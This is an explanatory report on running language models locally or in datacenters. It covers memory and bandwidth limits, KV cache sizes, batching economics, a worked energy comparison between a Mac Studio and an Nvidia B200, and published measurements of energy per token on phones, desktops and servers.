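# Running AI models locally or in datacenters: efficiency, privacy and governance

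## What running a model involves and where it can happen

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly calculating a likely next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer sets during training, and anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model. Running a trained model to produce an answer is called inference. Local inference takes place on hardware that the user or their organisation controls, such as a phone, a laptop or an office server. Hosted inference takes place on a provider's servers, which the user reaches over a network. The choice between them affects how much money and energy an answer takes, who can read the conversation, and who can notice or stop misuse.

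### From prompt to answer

Suppose a user pastes in a long letter and asks for a summary. Before the model can run, the computer must copy its weights from storage into memory that the processor can read quickly. A laptop does this when the user opens the model, while a busy hosted service keeps the weights loaded all the time. Software then splits the letter and the question into tokens, which are the words or pieces of words that a model processes and generates. In this example, the prompt is 3,000 tokens long and the answer is 200.

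Inference then has two phases. In prefill, the chip processes all 3,000 prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of the answer. In decode, it produces the other 199 one at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. As Ma and Patterson (2026) explain in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*, prefill is usually limited by how fast the chip can calculate, while decode is limited by memory bandwidth, the number of bytes per second that the chip can read from its memory.

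The KV (for "key-value") cache links the two phases. For every token already processed, it stores two sets of numbers that later tokens will need. Without it, the chip would have to process the whole letter again for each new token. The cache removes most of the arithmetic from decode, and *HyPAIC* (2026), a hardware design for personal AI computers, attributes decode's dependence on memory to this reduction. The remaining work is mostly reading from memory. According to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a chip serving a single conversation fetches the weights, uses them once and fetches them again for the next token, while its arithmetic units are largely idle. The chip also rereads the cache at every step, and the cache grows with every token.

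*Understanding Bottlenecks for Efficiently Serving LLM Inference With KV Offloading* (2026) puts the cache of Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model, at about 500 kilobytes per token. At that rate, the letter and its summary would take 1.6 gigabytes (GB), and a conversation of 100,000 tokens would take 50 GB. Reasoning models produce longer sequences because they generate intermediate "thinking" tokens before the visible answer, and each of those tokens requires a decode step and takes up space in the cache.

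A datacenter chip or group of chips can advance many conversations in a single step. Grouping conversations this way, into a batch, lowers the cost of each answer because the hardware reads the model's weights once for the whole batch. Someone running a model just for themselves usually has a batch of one.

### How much memory a model takes

Developers describe the size of a model by its number of parameters, which for this purpose means its number of weights. The memory that the weights occupy follows from a short rule:

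memory in bytes = parameters × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 32 billion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, takes up 32 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 16 billion bytes, or 16 GB. At 16 bits each, it would take up 64 GB. Storing the parameters with fewer bits, called quantization, is therefore the usual way to fit a model onto a smaller machine, though it can make the model's answers worse.

The rule covers only the weights, and the KV cache needs additional memory. Mixtral-8x7B, an older model with 47 billion parameters, needs 23.5 GB for its weights at 4 bits. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) lists it as fitting on a 24 GB graphics card, which leaves about half a gigabyte for the KV cache and everything else.

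Size also limits speed. If each decode step reads all the weights once, the maximum tokens per second for one conversation with plain decoding is the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the weights. *Local Inference*, a chapter by Baseten, which sells hosted inference, lists 1,792 GB per second for Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card and 819 GB per second for Apple's M3 Ultra. The 16 GB model could reach about 112 tokens per second on the Nvidia card and 51 on the Apple machine, before counting the cache. But the Nvidia card has 32 GB of memory and the M3 Ultra comes with up to 512 GB, so a 200 GB model fits only on the Apple machine.

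This speed calculation assumes a dense model, one that uses all its weights for every token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Ma and Patterson count 256 experts in DeepSeek-V3. The weights used for a given token, called the active parameters, determine the speed and power use of a query, as Saad-Falcon and colleagues point out, while the total number of parameters determines how much storage the model needs.

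A model can have far more parameters than it uses for each token. Observatoire IA Formation, a French university's AI observatory, lists Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning with 30 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active. At 4 bits, the model fills 15 GB of memory, but the chip reads only about 1.5 GB of weights per token. Apple's devices use both a dense model, AFM 3 Core, with 3 billion parameters, and AFM 3 Core Advanced, which has 20 billion but activates between 1 and 4 billion at a time. At equal precision, the larger model needs nearly seven times the storage, but the chip reads a broadly similar amount of data per token. The larger model therefore suits a machine with plenty of slow memory, which describes an Apple desktop better than a phone.

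### The places where inference happens

The free software llama.cpp did much to make local inference practical on ordinary computers. The programmer Georgi Gerganov began the project in March 2023, and it made Meta's LLaMA models run acceptably on the general-purpose processors and memory that most computer owners already had. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), a study of the project, notes that llama.cpp underlies Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that let people download and run models without much technical work.

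Phones are the most constrained place to run a model. Datacenter chips use stacks of high-bandwidth memory, which Ma and Patterson consider infeasible in mobile devices. They list a bandwidth of 1,638 GB per second for one current stack, compared with 51 GB per second for a module of low-power memory. Phones also have small batteries and poor cooling, so they run models with far fewer weights and handle shorter conversations. Laptops are less constrained, and workstations with a large graphics card or a large pool of shared memory are less constrained still. Baseten says high-end personal machines can run heavily quantized models with over 100 billion parameters.

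An organisation can also buy a server for its staff to share. Mitchell (2026), in *AI's future is being split between device and cloud*, reports that makers of office storage boxes such as Synology and QNAP now market their products for this use, and adds that readers should judge such claims with the commercial incentives behind them in mind. A customer who does not want to own hardware can rent chips in someone else's datacenter and install a model there. The remaining option is to use a service whose provider picks the hardware, loads the model and returns the answer. Large datacenters often run prefill and decode on separate machines, each suited to its phase, while a personal computer usually has to run both on the same hardware.

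One product can run models in several of these places. Ollama's users can run a model on their own hardware or a more powerful one in Ollama's cloud, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open-source AI developer tool Ollama raises $65M to grow its platform* (2026). Apple runs some models on the device and others on its servers, and Mitchell observes that the system, not the user, decides which handles a request. A person may therefore not know whether an answer came from their device.

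### Who controls the machine and who may hold the weights

Whether a model is open is separate from whether it runs locally, though people often use the two terms interchangeably. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, wherever it runs. Companies such as Fireworks (2026) sell access to models built on open weights that run in datacenters. A vendor-installed model runs on the user's own device, but the device or software maker that ships it doesn't publish its weights for others to use as they like. With the usual kind of closed model, the developer keeps the weights and sells access to the model's answers.

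The table sets out five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who controls the machine | Who may hold the weights | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model hosted by its developer | The developer or its cloud supplier | The developer and those it authorises | OpenAI's ChatGPT |
| Open-weight model hosted by a company | The hosting company | Anyone, under the licence | Models built on open weights and served by Fireworks |
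| Open-weight model on rented chips | The customer runs the software; a cloud company owns the hardware | Anyone, under the licence | Alibaba's Qwen on Runpod |
| Vendor-installed model on a device | The user owns the device; the vendor manages the model | The vendor, with copies on users' devices | Apple's AFM 3 Core |
| Open-weight model on the user's own hardware | The user | Anyone, under the licence | Meta's Muse Glimmer, run through Ollama |

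A customer who rents chips chooses the model and every setting, much as on a machine at home, but a cloud company owns the hardware and can cut off the account. Calling both arrangements "self-hosted" hides this difference. For example, a daily.dev summary of a report by Runpod, a company that rents out AI chips, calls Qwen the most-deployed "self-hosted" language model, based on deployments on Runpod's own platform.

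*Ollama in the Wild* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found the same thing by scanning the internet daily for a year for Ollama installations that answered requests from strangers. The five networks with the most installations all belonged to cloud or hosting companies. Among the 43% of addresses with registered names, cloud and hosting providers accounted for 57%. The scan probably overstates the cloud's share because it could reach only exposed installations and would miss a laptop behind a home router. Still, it shows that running Ollama does not necessarily mean running a model at home.

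Vendor-installed models divide control in another way, because the user owns the machine while the vendor decides which model is on it and when it changes. Google's Chrome browser, for example, can download a small model, Gemini Nano, to the user's computer. Google's *Understand built-in model management in Chrome* (2025) explains that the download starts when a website or extension first calls a feature that needs the model, and that Chrome updates and removes the model automatically. The weights are stored on the user's disk, in a file that PhoneArena's *Chrome is silently reserving 4GB on your device for no apparent reason* reports is about 4 GB. Google told critics that users can turn the model off and delete it.

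### How much AI use is local

Most use of language models appears to be hosted, but nobody has a good figure for the rest. Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that queries go "predominantly" to frontier models (the most capable available at a given time) in central cloud infrastructure. Baseten also places most inference in the cloud and says phones account for most of what happens on devices, but neither source gives a percentage.

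In *Agents at the Edge*, the market research firm IDC similarly concludes that the first generation of computers sold for their AI features "didn't shift much inference from the cloud" (Mainelli and Ma, 2026). Mainelli and Ma blame operating-system makers who promised more than they delivered, software firms that did not adopt the new AI processors, savings that failed to appear, and cloud models that "remained vastly superior". They forecast that AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, will give devices a second chance.

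Data on local use are poor because a model running on someone's own machine need not leave a record with any provider. *The Misunderstood Small Model Market*, a post on the Mozilla.ai blog, makes this point about a report from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hosted models. The report found that small models were losing share. But small models are the easiest to run at home, where OpenRouter cannot count them, so the decline may be real or may only reflect users switching to running them locally. The gap in the data is real, though Mozilla.ai has an interest in the argument because it offers a tool for tracking local use.

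Surveys of the public can also miss AI that runs on people's own devices. About half of US adults said in February 2026 that they used AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). The examples in the question were ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which are all hosted services, so someone whose phone summarises messages on the device could reasonably have answered no.

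Developers are easier to survey, but the surveys cover whether they use open models, not where those models run. SlashData's *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* reports a May 2026 survey of 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications, of whom 79% used open models and 71% used closed ones. The investment firm Amplify Partners surveyed over 1,000 engineers for *The 2026 AI Engineering Report* (2026) and found that only 45% used open-weight models, and more than nine in ten of those also used closed ones. A gap that wide suggests that the result depends heavily on who is surveyed. Amplify Partners also found that 45% of respondents had bought their model serving and 23% had built their own. Of the figures here, these are probably the closest to a measure of location, although a team that builds its own serving software may well run it on rented chips. Mozilla estimates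 that open models power roughly a third of AI usage, but this does not show where they run either.

The most striking evidence of growth comes from Ollama's own numbers. The company counts 8.9 million developers a month, double the figure for January, and close to a million installations a week, according to The Next Web's *Ollama raises $65M as its open-model runner hits nearly 9M developers* (July 2026). Doubling in about six months means gaining some 170,000 monthly users a week, so most installations must be repeats, extra machines or people who soon stop. Some of the 8.9 million also use Ollama's cloud. Tunguz, an investor in Ollama, writes in *8.9 Million AI Users* (2026) that he runs 70 to 80% of his work locally and sends the harder tasks to that cloud, but one enthusiast's habit does not show what is typical. The scan by Xu and colleagues found only 16,059 reachable addresses on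 its last day because it cannot detect properly configured local installations.

Vendor-installed models may be the largest unknown. They do small jobs such as summarising a page or cleaning up dictation, and one browser update can make them available to more people than have heard of Ollama. PhoneArena puts Chrome's user base at over 3.4 billion. It is unclear how many of those users have a device that can run Gemini Nano, and having the 4 GB model file on a device doesn't show that anyone has used it.

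## Why serving many users at once is cheaper

A datacenter can produce an answer with less energy and money than a personal computer mainly because its chips share each reading of the weights across a batch of conversations. The saving is limited because the chip must also read each conversation's KV cache separately. Calculating how long a decode step takes shows how large the saving can get and how many users a service needs to reach it.

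### The time of one decode step

In each step, the chip does two jobs. It multiplies the active weights by the numbers that represent each conversation's latest token, and it reads the weights and every conversation's KV cache from memory. The jobs can overlap, so the step takes at least as long as the slower one:

compute time = 2 × B × N ÷ F

memory time = (W + B × K) ÷ M

step time ≥ the larger of the two

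B is the batch size, N the number of active parameters, F the number of arithmetic operations the chip performs per second, W the size of the weights in bytes, K the size of one conversation's KV cache, and M the memory bandwidth. The factor of 2 is there because each weight is used in one multiplication and one addition.

Reiner Pope, who heads the chip start-up MatX, worked through this model in an April 2026 blackboard lecture, *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) starts from the same two terms and adds network delays between chips.

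A step produces B tokens, so dividing by B gives the time per token:

compute time per token = 2 × N ÷ F

memory time per token = W ÷ (B × M) + K ÷ M

If the chip's rental price and power draw are fixed, money and energy per token follow the same pattern. Batch size does not affect the compute term. It does not affect the KV term either, because one user's conversation history is of no use in answering another user. The weight-reading term halves whenever the batch doubles, so the first few users bring most of the saving. A batch of 8 already removes seven-eighths of that term.

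Batching helps mixture-of-experts models less at first, because different conversations need different experts and the chip has to read more of the model for a batch than for one conversation. Erdil estimates the share of experts read in a step as 1 − (1 − 1/s)^B, where B is the number of conversations in the batch and s is the total number of experts divided by the number active for each token. If s is 32, one conversation reads about 3% of the experts and a batch of 64 reads about 87%. The chip therefore produces 64 times as many tokens but reads about 28 times as much expert data. The amount of expert data read per token falls greatly only when the batch is well beyond the size at which the chip reads nearly every expert.

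All this applies to decode. In prefill, the tokens in a single user's prompt already share each reading of the weights. Providers' prices reflect this difference. Pope recalls output tokens costing three to five times as much as input tokens, and Erdil's model predicts a ratio of about three for Llama 3 70B, an older Meta model.

### A worked example

We can compare a desktop computer and a datacenter chip running the same dense model, which has 32 billion parameters at 4 bits and occupies 16 GB. The desktop is a Mac Studio with the basic M4 Max chip, which has a memory bandwidth of 410 GB per second according to Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists the computer's maximum power draw as 145 W at the wall. A faster version of the M4 Max has a bandwidth of 546 GB per second and could produce 34 tokens per second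 instead of 26, but Apple's power figures don't cover it.

The datacenter chip is Nvidia's B200. *NVIDIA B200*, a page by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, lists 8,000 GB per second of bandwidth, 180 GB of memory and 9,000 trillion 4-bit operations per second. The chip alone draws up to 1,000 W, and its share of the server's processor, networking and cooling brings the total to 1,710 W. The total is the fairer figure to compare with Apple's. Nvidia gives a maximum of about 14.3 kW for a complete eight-chip server, or roughly 1,790 W per chip, so the 1,710 W estimate looks reasonable.

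The table shows the theoretical limits. The rows with context assume 8,000 tokens per conversation, roughly 6,000 English words.

| Machine and batch | Context | Data read per token | Tokens per second for each user | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio, 1 user | Almost none | 16 GB | 26 | 5.7 J |
| B200, 1 user | Almost none | 16 GB | 500 | 3.4 J |
| B200, 64 users | Almost none | 0.25 GB | 500 | 0.05 J |
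| Mac Studio, 1 user | 8,000 tokens | 18.1 GB | 23 | 6.4 J |
| B200, 1 user | 8,000 tokens | 18.1 GB | 442 | 3.9 J |
| B200, 64 users | 8,000 tokens | 2.35 GB | 53 | 0.5 J |

With almost no context, the desktop needs 39 milliseconds to read the weights and the B200 needs 2. For one user, the B200 is about 20 times faster but only 1.65 times as energy-efficient, because it also draws nearly 12 times the power. With 64 users, each step on the B200 still takes 2 milliseconds, since the arithmetic for the whole batch takes less than half a millisecond. Its energy per token therefore falls by a factor of 64. The desktop then uses about 106 times as much energy per token as the B200, with a factor of 1.65 coming from the B200's better hardware and a factor of 64 from batching.

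Counting only the 1,000 W that the chip itself draws, the B200 would use 2 joules per token when serving one user. In a batch of 64 users, it would use 0.03 joules per token, or 0.29 if each user has 8,000 tokens of context. At SemiAnalysis's retail rental price of $2.60 an hour, a million tokens with that much context would cost at least $1.63 for one user and $0.21 in a batch of 64.

Actual speeds are lower on both machines, and the power figures are maximums that a chip may not reach while it waits for memory. Datacenter hardware falls especially far short when serving one person. In SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles*, an August 2026 test ran GLM-5, a large Chinese open-weight model, on a server with eight B200s. At 8 bits per weight, memory bandwidth would allow about 1,500 tokens per second for one user. Software built for a single user reached 494, and the best result from conventional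 software at that precision was 136. Much of the lost time is spent starting and synchronising thousands of small programs on the chips. Batching also spreads this delay over many users, so the real difference between serving one user and serving 64 on such a server is probably larger than the table shows.

### Why long conversations reduce the saving

The B200's energy per token rises tenfold when each of the 64 users has 8,000 tokens of context, while the desktop's rises by only 13%. The reason is the size of the KV cache:

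KV cache in bytes = 2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer adds pairs of lists of numbers to the cache. Each pair consists of a key and a value, which accounts for the 2. The number of KV heads is the number of pairs per layer, and the head dimension is the length of each list. The example uses the design of Alibaba's Qwen3-32B. Hugging Face's *Qwen3 32B FP4* page lists 64 layers and 8 KV heads, and the head dimension is 128. With 2 bytes per number, each token takes up 262,144 bytes, and 8,000 tokens take up 2.1 GB.

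On the desktop, a 2.1 GB cache adds little to the 16 GB of weights. The B200 must read the caches of all 64 users in every step, 134 GB in total, so the step takes 19 milliseconds instead of 2. The users share one set of weights, which comes to only 0.25 GB each, but every user needs a separate 2.1 GB cache. The desktop's energy disadvantage therefore falls from 106-fold to about 13-fold.

Adding more users would save little more energy. Even an unlimited batch could remove only the remaining 0.25 GB per token, which would reduce the energy from 0.5 to 0.45 joules. The B200 would also run out of memory at 78 conversations of this length.

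Making the cache smaller helps. vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, can store the cache at 8 bits per number. One configuration on its *Qwen3 32B* page does this and handles up to 135 conversations at once, each with up to 9,216 tokens. Halving the cache this way would reduce the energy in the example to about 0.28 joules per token for a batch of 64. The desktop would save far less energy, so the datacenter's advantage would grow again, to about 22-fold.

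The model's design has an even larger effect. Erdil estimates that the cache of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters, takes up about 360 KB per token. With 100,000 tokens of context, each conversation needs 36 GB, and the chips spend more time reading caches than weights once the batch exceeds about seven conversations. Reading the cache alone would cost about $6 per million tokens on Nvidia's older H100 chips at $2 an hour. DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache to about 60 KB per token.

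A compressed cache requires the chip to do more arithmetic, which the two-term model leaves out. Pope considers this extra work negligible until the context reaches millions of tokens, but Erdil finds that in models with DeepSeek's compressed cache it can become the bottleneck at around ten thousand tokens. For those models, the simple formula underestimates the computation needed for long conversations.

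Closed models may have much smaller caches. Google charged 50% more for Gemini 3.1 when the context exceeded 200,000 tokens, and Pope guesses that this is roughly where reading the cache starts to take longer than the arithmetic. If so, and if the model has 100 billion active parameters, its cache would be less than 2 KB per token, over a hundred times smaller than Qwen3-32B's. Pope calls this estimate plausible, if perhaps a little small. It is weak evidence about Gemini, because both the parameter count and the link between price and hardware are guesses.

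### How many users a service needs

With short contexts, a larger batch lowers the cost per token until reading the weights takes no longer than the arithmetic. After that, adding users makes each step slower without making tokens cheaper. Pope finds this point by ignoring the KV cache and setting the two times equal:

efficient batch ≈ 300 × total parameters ÷ active parameters

The 300 comes from the ratio of the chip's arithmetic speed to its memory bandwidth, and Pope says the figure has stayed fairly stable across generations of Nvidia hardware. For the B200 with 4-bit weights, it is 281 based on the chip's specifications. A dense model therefore needs a batch of about 300. A mixture-of-experts model needs a larger batch, because the chip reads many weights that any single token does not use.

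For a model like DeepSeek-V3, Pope assumes that 32 of 256 experts are active. This ratio of 8 gives a batch of 2,400, which Pope rounds to about 2,000 conversations. The parameter counts Pope quotes for the same model (700 billion total, 37 billion active) give a ratio of 19 and a batch of nearly 5,700. Pope adds that operators often double or triple the theoretical figure because real hardware is less efficient. The rule therefore gives only a rough estimate of a few thousand conversations.

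Pope then calculates how much traffic a batch of 2,000 conversations produces. A step typically takes 15 to 20 milliseconds, about the time a chip needs to read its entire memory once. A longer step would let the chip read the same data twice, which serves no purpose. At around 64 steps per second, the batch produces 128,000 tokens per second. Pope recalls that Gemini's worldwide traffic is in the hundreds of millions of tokens per second, so a service with about a thousandth of that traffic could be efficient.

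One rack of 72 chips can run a batch like this. The experts sit on different chips, and any chip may have to send data to any other. Connections within a rack are about eight times faster than those between racks, so providers have a strong reason to keep each copy of the model in one rack. When demand exceeds what one rack can handle, the provider can set up another copy, but that copy has to read its own weights and is no cheaper per token than the first. Erdil similarly concludes, for the simple case of one chip, that once the batch is large enough, extra requests should go to another copy.

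One busy rack therefore gets most of the saving from batching. A company with a thousand racks may pay less for electricity or chips, but it gains little more from sharing weights. Pope has an interest in how people think about this hardware, and Dwarkesh Patel, who hosted the lecture, has invested in MatX. But readers can easily check the rule against published specifications, and it does not depend on the estimate of Gemini's traffic.

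Keeping a rack busy takes many more than 2,000 users, because the 2,000 conversations in the batch are all producing tokens at the same moment. If each person had an answer in progress 5% of the time, it would take 40,000 people to keep the batch full. Small models need far fewer users. In the worked example with 8,000 tokens of context, running eight conversations at once reduces the B200's energy use from 3.9 to 0.88 joules per token, so a server shared by one organisation can get much of the benefit.

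#### The price of speed

Erdil's model leads to smaller batches because it includes the time chips spend communicating. When several chips split each layer of an AI model between them, they have to exchange results. Erdil assumes four exchanges per layer, each with a fixed delay of about 7 microseconds, plus about 4 microseconds to start the next calculation. In an AI model with 80 layers, these delays add about 3.5 milliseconds to every step. The amount of data exchanged also grows with the batch, so a provider that wants to produce tokens quickly has to keep the batch small.

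Assuming that customers value speed highly, Erdil calculates that the best arrangement for DeepSeek-V3 is 54 H100 chips with a batch of 247. Each user gets 116 tokens per second, and a million tokens cost $1.10. Pope's batch of 2,000 gives each user roughly half that speed. The results differ partly because Pope looks for the point where tokens become cheapest, while Erdil looks for the combination of price and speed that customers would choose. Both put the efficient scale at dozens of chips, far fewer than the largest AI companies have.

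In one set of results that SemiAnalysis published, raising the speed for each user about tenfold, from 25 to 260 tokens per second, cut each chip's output about thirtyfold, from 5,900 tokens per second to 200. Patel notes that some coding services charge six times as much for tokens that arrive 2.5 times as fast. Pope argues that a cheaper "slow mode" would offer limited savings, because waiting longer cannot reduce the arithmetic or the KV reads that each user needs.

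### Keeping the batch full

Users send their requests at different times, and some answers are much longer than others. If a service had to assemble a complete batch and then wait for its longest answer to finish, many places in the batch would be empty. Continuous batching avoids this by letting the batch change at every step. A new conversation joins once the service has processed its prompt and leaves as soon as its answer is complete. A 200-token answer takes up a place for about 200 steps, or four seconds at 20 milliseconds per step, and then another user's request can use that place.

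Pope compares the process to a train that leaves every 20 milliseconds, full or not. A request that just misses one train waits up to 20 milliseconds for the next, then another 20 for the step to finish. It waits longer if the next train is full. At busy times, sharing a chip therefore adds little delay before a token appears, though each step takes longer than it would for one person.

Continuous batching helps only when there are enough requests to batch. A B200 draws about 140 W when idle, according to the *hardware overview* from Vultr, a cloud company that rents out these chips. That is almost as much as the Mac Studio draws at full load, while an idle Mac Studio draws 6 W. The eight chips in a server would use about 18 kilowatt-hours over 16 idle hours, before counting the rest of the machine. An organisation that buys a server for a few occasional users could easily lose the saving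 to idle power, whereas a public service can fill quiet hours with requests from other time zones or with jobs that are not urgent.

### What a lone user can recover

Someone running a model at home can also get more than one token from each reading of the weights. One way is speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single step. The large model accepts each drafted token with a probability that depends on how likely it was to produce that token. When it first rejects a token, it replaces that token and discards the rest of the draft. This procedure preserves the large model's output probabilities exactly, so the answers are no worse.

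The drafted tokens work like a small batch from one conversation. Because they share a history, the chip reads the KV cache once for all of them, which it cannot do for different users. If the large model accepts each token with probability a, and the draft contains g tokens, Erdil estimates that each step yields an average of (1 − a^g) ÷ (1 − a) tokens. With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of accepting each, a step yields about three. In Erdil's model, this raises the speed of Llama 3.1 405B from 35 to 71 tokens per second and the cost per token by 12%.

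Suppose the Mac Studio in the worked example used a drafting model with 3 billion parameters at 4 bits. To draft four tokens, the computer would read 1.5 GB four times, then read 18.1 GB to check them. If each round produced about three tokens, energy use would fall from 6.4 to 2.9 joules per token. Hosted services can also use a drafting model. The B200 with 64 users would go from 0.5 to about 0.18 joules, so the desktop would still use more energy per token.

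Running several agents in parallel narrows the gap. If a user asks four agents to work on different parts of a task, the computer can process them as a batch of four. With 8,000 tokens of context per agent, the Mac Studio would read 24.4 GB per step and produce 67 tokens per second in total, at 2.2 joules per token. The B200 would gain almost nothing from the extra agents because its batch is already large, so its advantage would shrink from 13-fold to about fourfold. This only works if the task divides into parallel parts, and each agent would produce 17 tokens per second, compared with 23 for an agent working alone. Eight agents would need nearly 33 GB for the weights and caches, leaving very little of the computer's 36 GB for anything else.

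## Measured energy use and cost

Most measurements show that a personal device uses about 3 to 30 times as much energy per answer as a busy datacenter running the same model. Part of that range comes from differences in hardware, and the rest from what researchers count. Some measure only the graphics chip, while others include the whole machine or the carbon emitted in making it.

Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A joule is the energy used at one watt for one second, and a watt-hour (Wh) is 3,600 joules.

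### The "Intelligence per Watt" study

Saad-Falcon and colleagues, at Stanford University and the AI cloud company Together AI, tested more than 20 local models on eight kinds of AI chip. They counted a model as local if it had at most 20 billion active parameters. The models answered 500,000 real ChatGPT prompts, 500,000 reasoning problems and 38,500 exam questions, each needing a single reply. The reasoning problems and exam questions came with reference answers. For the chat prompts, an AI judge compared each reply with one from Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a win or tie counted as a success.

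The study uses two main measures:

intelligence per watt = share of questions answered correctly ÷ average power in watts

intelligence per joule = share of questions answered correctly ÷ average energy per question in joules

Electricity bills and emissions depend on energy use, measured in joules, and a slow machine with a low power draw may use more energy by the time it finishes. In a small test on computer-terminal tasks, a Mac with an M4 Max chip drew 295 W and took 22 seconds per query to run the model MiniMax-M2.5. A server with eight H100 chips drew 1,151 W and took 2 seconds. The Mac's score per watt was 3.7 times higher, but it used 2.9 times as much energy.

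The best single local model, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B, answered 71.3% of the questions. It did better on chat (88.9%) than on the reasoning problems (64.9%). The best local model of 2023 answered 23.2% overall, and the best of 2024 answered 48.7%. Intelligence per watt rose 5.3-fold over the two years. More correct answers contributed a factor of 3.1, and lower power contributed a factor of 1.7.

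GPT-OSS-120B's weights take up 60 GB at 4 bits, which is too large for an ordinary laptop, and the study ran it on a Mac with 128 GB of memory. Qwen3-8B, which fits on an ordinary laptop, answered 57.5%.

The study's headline figure of 88.7% is the share of questions that at least one of the local models answered correctly. A user could get that result only by knowing in advance which model to ask for each question. The method also counts lucky guesses as correct. On an exam with ten options per question, 20 models guessing independently at random would score 88%. The local models together beat the cloud models on three of the four test sets for the same reason, since the researchers could pick from more than 20 local models but only three cloud ones. The 71.3% figure is the better guide to what one installed model can do, although for chat, success means matching Qwen3-235B rather than the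 best model available.

### The same model on a Mac and in a datacenter

Running one question at a time, Nvidia's B200 scored 1.4 times higher per watt than the M4 Max and 1.6 to 2.3 times higher per joule. Running 64 questions at once raised the B200's score per joule by a further 11 to 20 times. Its power draw rose from 255 W to 883 W, but the energy per question for Qwen3-8B fell from 6,449 joules to 548. Together, the two effects make the B200's score per joule about 28 times the M4 Max's for Qwen3-8B and 31 times for GPT-OSS-120B.

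The Mac's power readings look too high, at least for the Qwen3 models. Dividing each model's success rate by its intelligence per watt gives a draw of about 350 W for the graphics processor alone, while Apple lists a maximum of 145 W for an entire Mac Studio with the basic M4 Max. The study used a faster version of the chip, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole difference. If the real figure was near 145 W, the Mac would match or beat the B200 on single questions, and the B200's advantage with 64 questions would be about 11-fold for Qwen3-8B. That is close to the 13-fold gap calculated earlier for a different model with 8,000 tokens of context.

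*Understanding Efficiency* (Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni, 2026) measured the effect of batching while keeping the chip the same, by sending 10,000 requests to Llama 3.1 8B on an H100. A standard software library that handled requests one by one used 0.12 Wh per request. A server program with continuous batching used 0.0096 Wh, 12.5 times less. The same program served the larger Llama 3.1 70B on four H100s for 0.024 Wh per request, a fifth of what the small model used without batching. Some of the saving came from another feature of the server program, which combines many small calculations into fewer large ones.

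When the requests arrived exactly half a second apart, the reported energy fell to 0.0011 Wh, about 100 times less than the starting point. This can't be the chip's full consumption, because 0.0011 Wh is only 4 joules, and Delavande and colleagues found that an idle H100 draws around 120 W, or 60 joules in half a second. The 12.5-fold result is more believable and fits the B200 measurements.

### Phones and home graphics cards

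Phones compare better with datacenters on energy use than the Mac does. In *The Battery Price of edge AI*, Guégain and Coignion (2026) ran small models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on a Pixel 8, an iPhone 14 and a server with an A100, an older Nvidia datacenter chip. On average, the phones used three times as much energy per token as the server did when it handled 100 prompts together. But when the server handled one prompt at a time, it used 5.4 times as much energy per token as it did in batches, which was more than the phones used. Someone who rents a whole datacenter chip for private use may therefore use more energy than someone running the same small model on a phone.

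Heat limits how long a phone can run a model at full speed. *LLM Inference at the Edge* (Tummalapalli, Pal and colleagues, 2026) tested several devices by having each generate the same long essay 20 times, with a one-second pause between essays. The iPhone 16 Pro started at about 40 tokens per second and slowed to 24, a loss of 41.5%. Most of the drop came by the third essay. Samsung's Galaxy S24 Ultra lost only about 15%, but the researchers had turned off its screen and shortened the context to keep it cool. A laptop with an Nvidia RTX 4050 held steady at 132 tokens per second and 34 W. A phone can answer an occasional question at full speed, but an agent that works for an hour will run at the slower rate.

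*Energy Efficiency of Locally Deployed LLMs* (Zähl, Dalipaj and colleagues, 2026) tested models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on an RTX 4060 Ti, a desktop graphics card. The largest model needed about nine times as much energy per token as the smallest. Turning on the reasoning mode of Qwen3.5 4B barely changed the energy per token, but it raised the energy per prompt from 879 to 3,590 joules because the model generated many more tokens.

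The table compares some of these results, which cover different parts of each machine.

| Source | Device | Model | What the figure covers | Energy per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zähl and colleagues | RTX 4060 Ti | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Graphics card | 0.27 J |
| Zähl and colleagues | RTX 4060 Ti | Qwen2.5 7B | Graphics card | 2.48 J |
| Tummalapalli and colleagues | RTX 4050 laptop | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Graphics chip | 0.30 J |
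| Tummalapalli and colleagues | Galaxy S24 Ultra | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Battery, with the screen off | 0.15 J |

The Samsung phone's energy figure is half the laptop's because it leaves out the 91 seconds the phone spent processing the prompt, which was longer than it spent generating the answer. If the phone drew the same power throughout, its full figure would be about 0.37 joules per token, slightly more than the laptop's.

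A low-power device can also use more energy than a faster one because it takes longer to finish. Alvarez, Genuardi and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Energy Efficiency of Local LLMs*, metered power at the cable while running Llama 3.1 8B without using a graphics processor. A MacBook Pro M2 drew up to 43 W and used at most 0.16 Wh per prompt. A Raspberry Pi 5, a small hobbyist computer, drew only 14 W but used up to 0.34 Wh because it took nearly seven times as long. The MacBook's figure is about 17 times what Delavande and colleagues measured for the same model on a batching server, although the prompts differed and the MacBook would probably have used less energy with its graphics processor.

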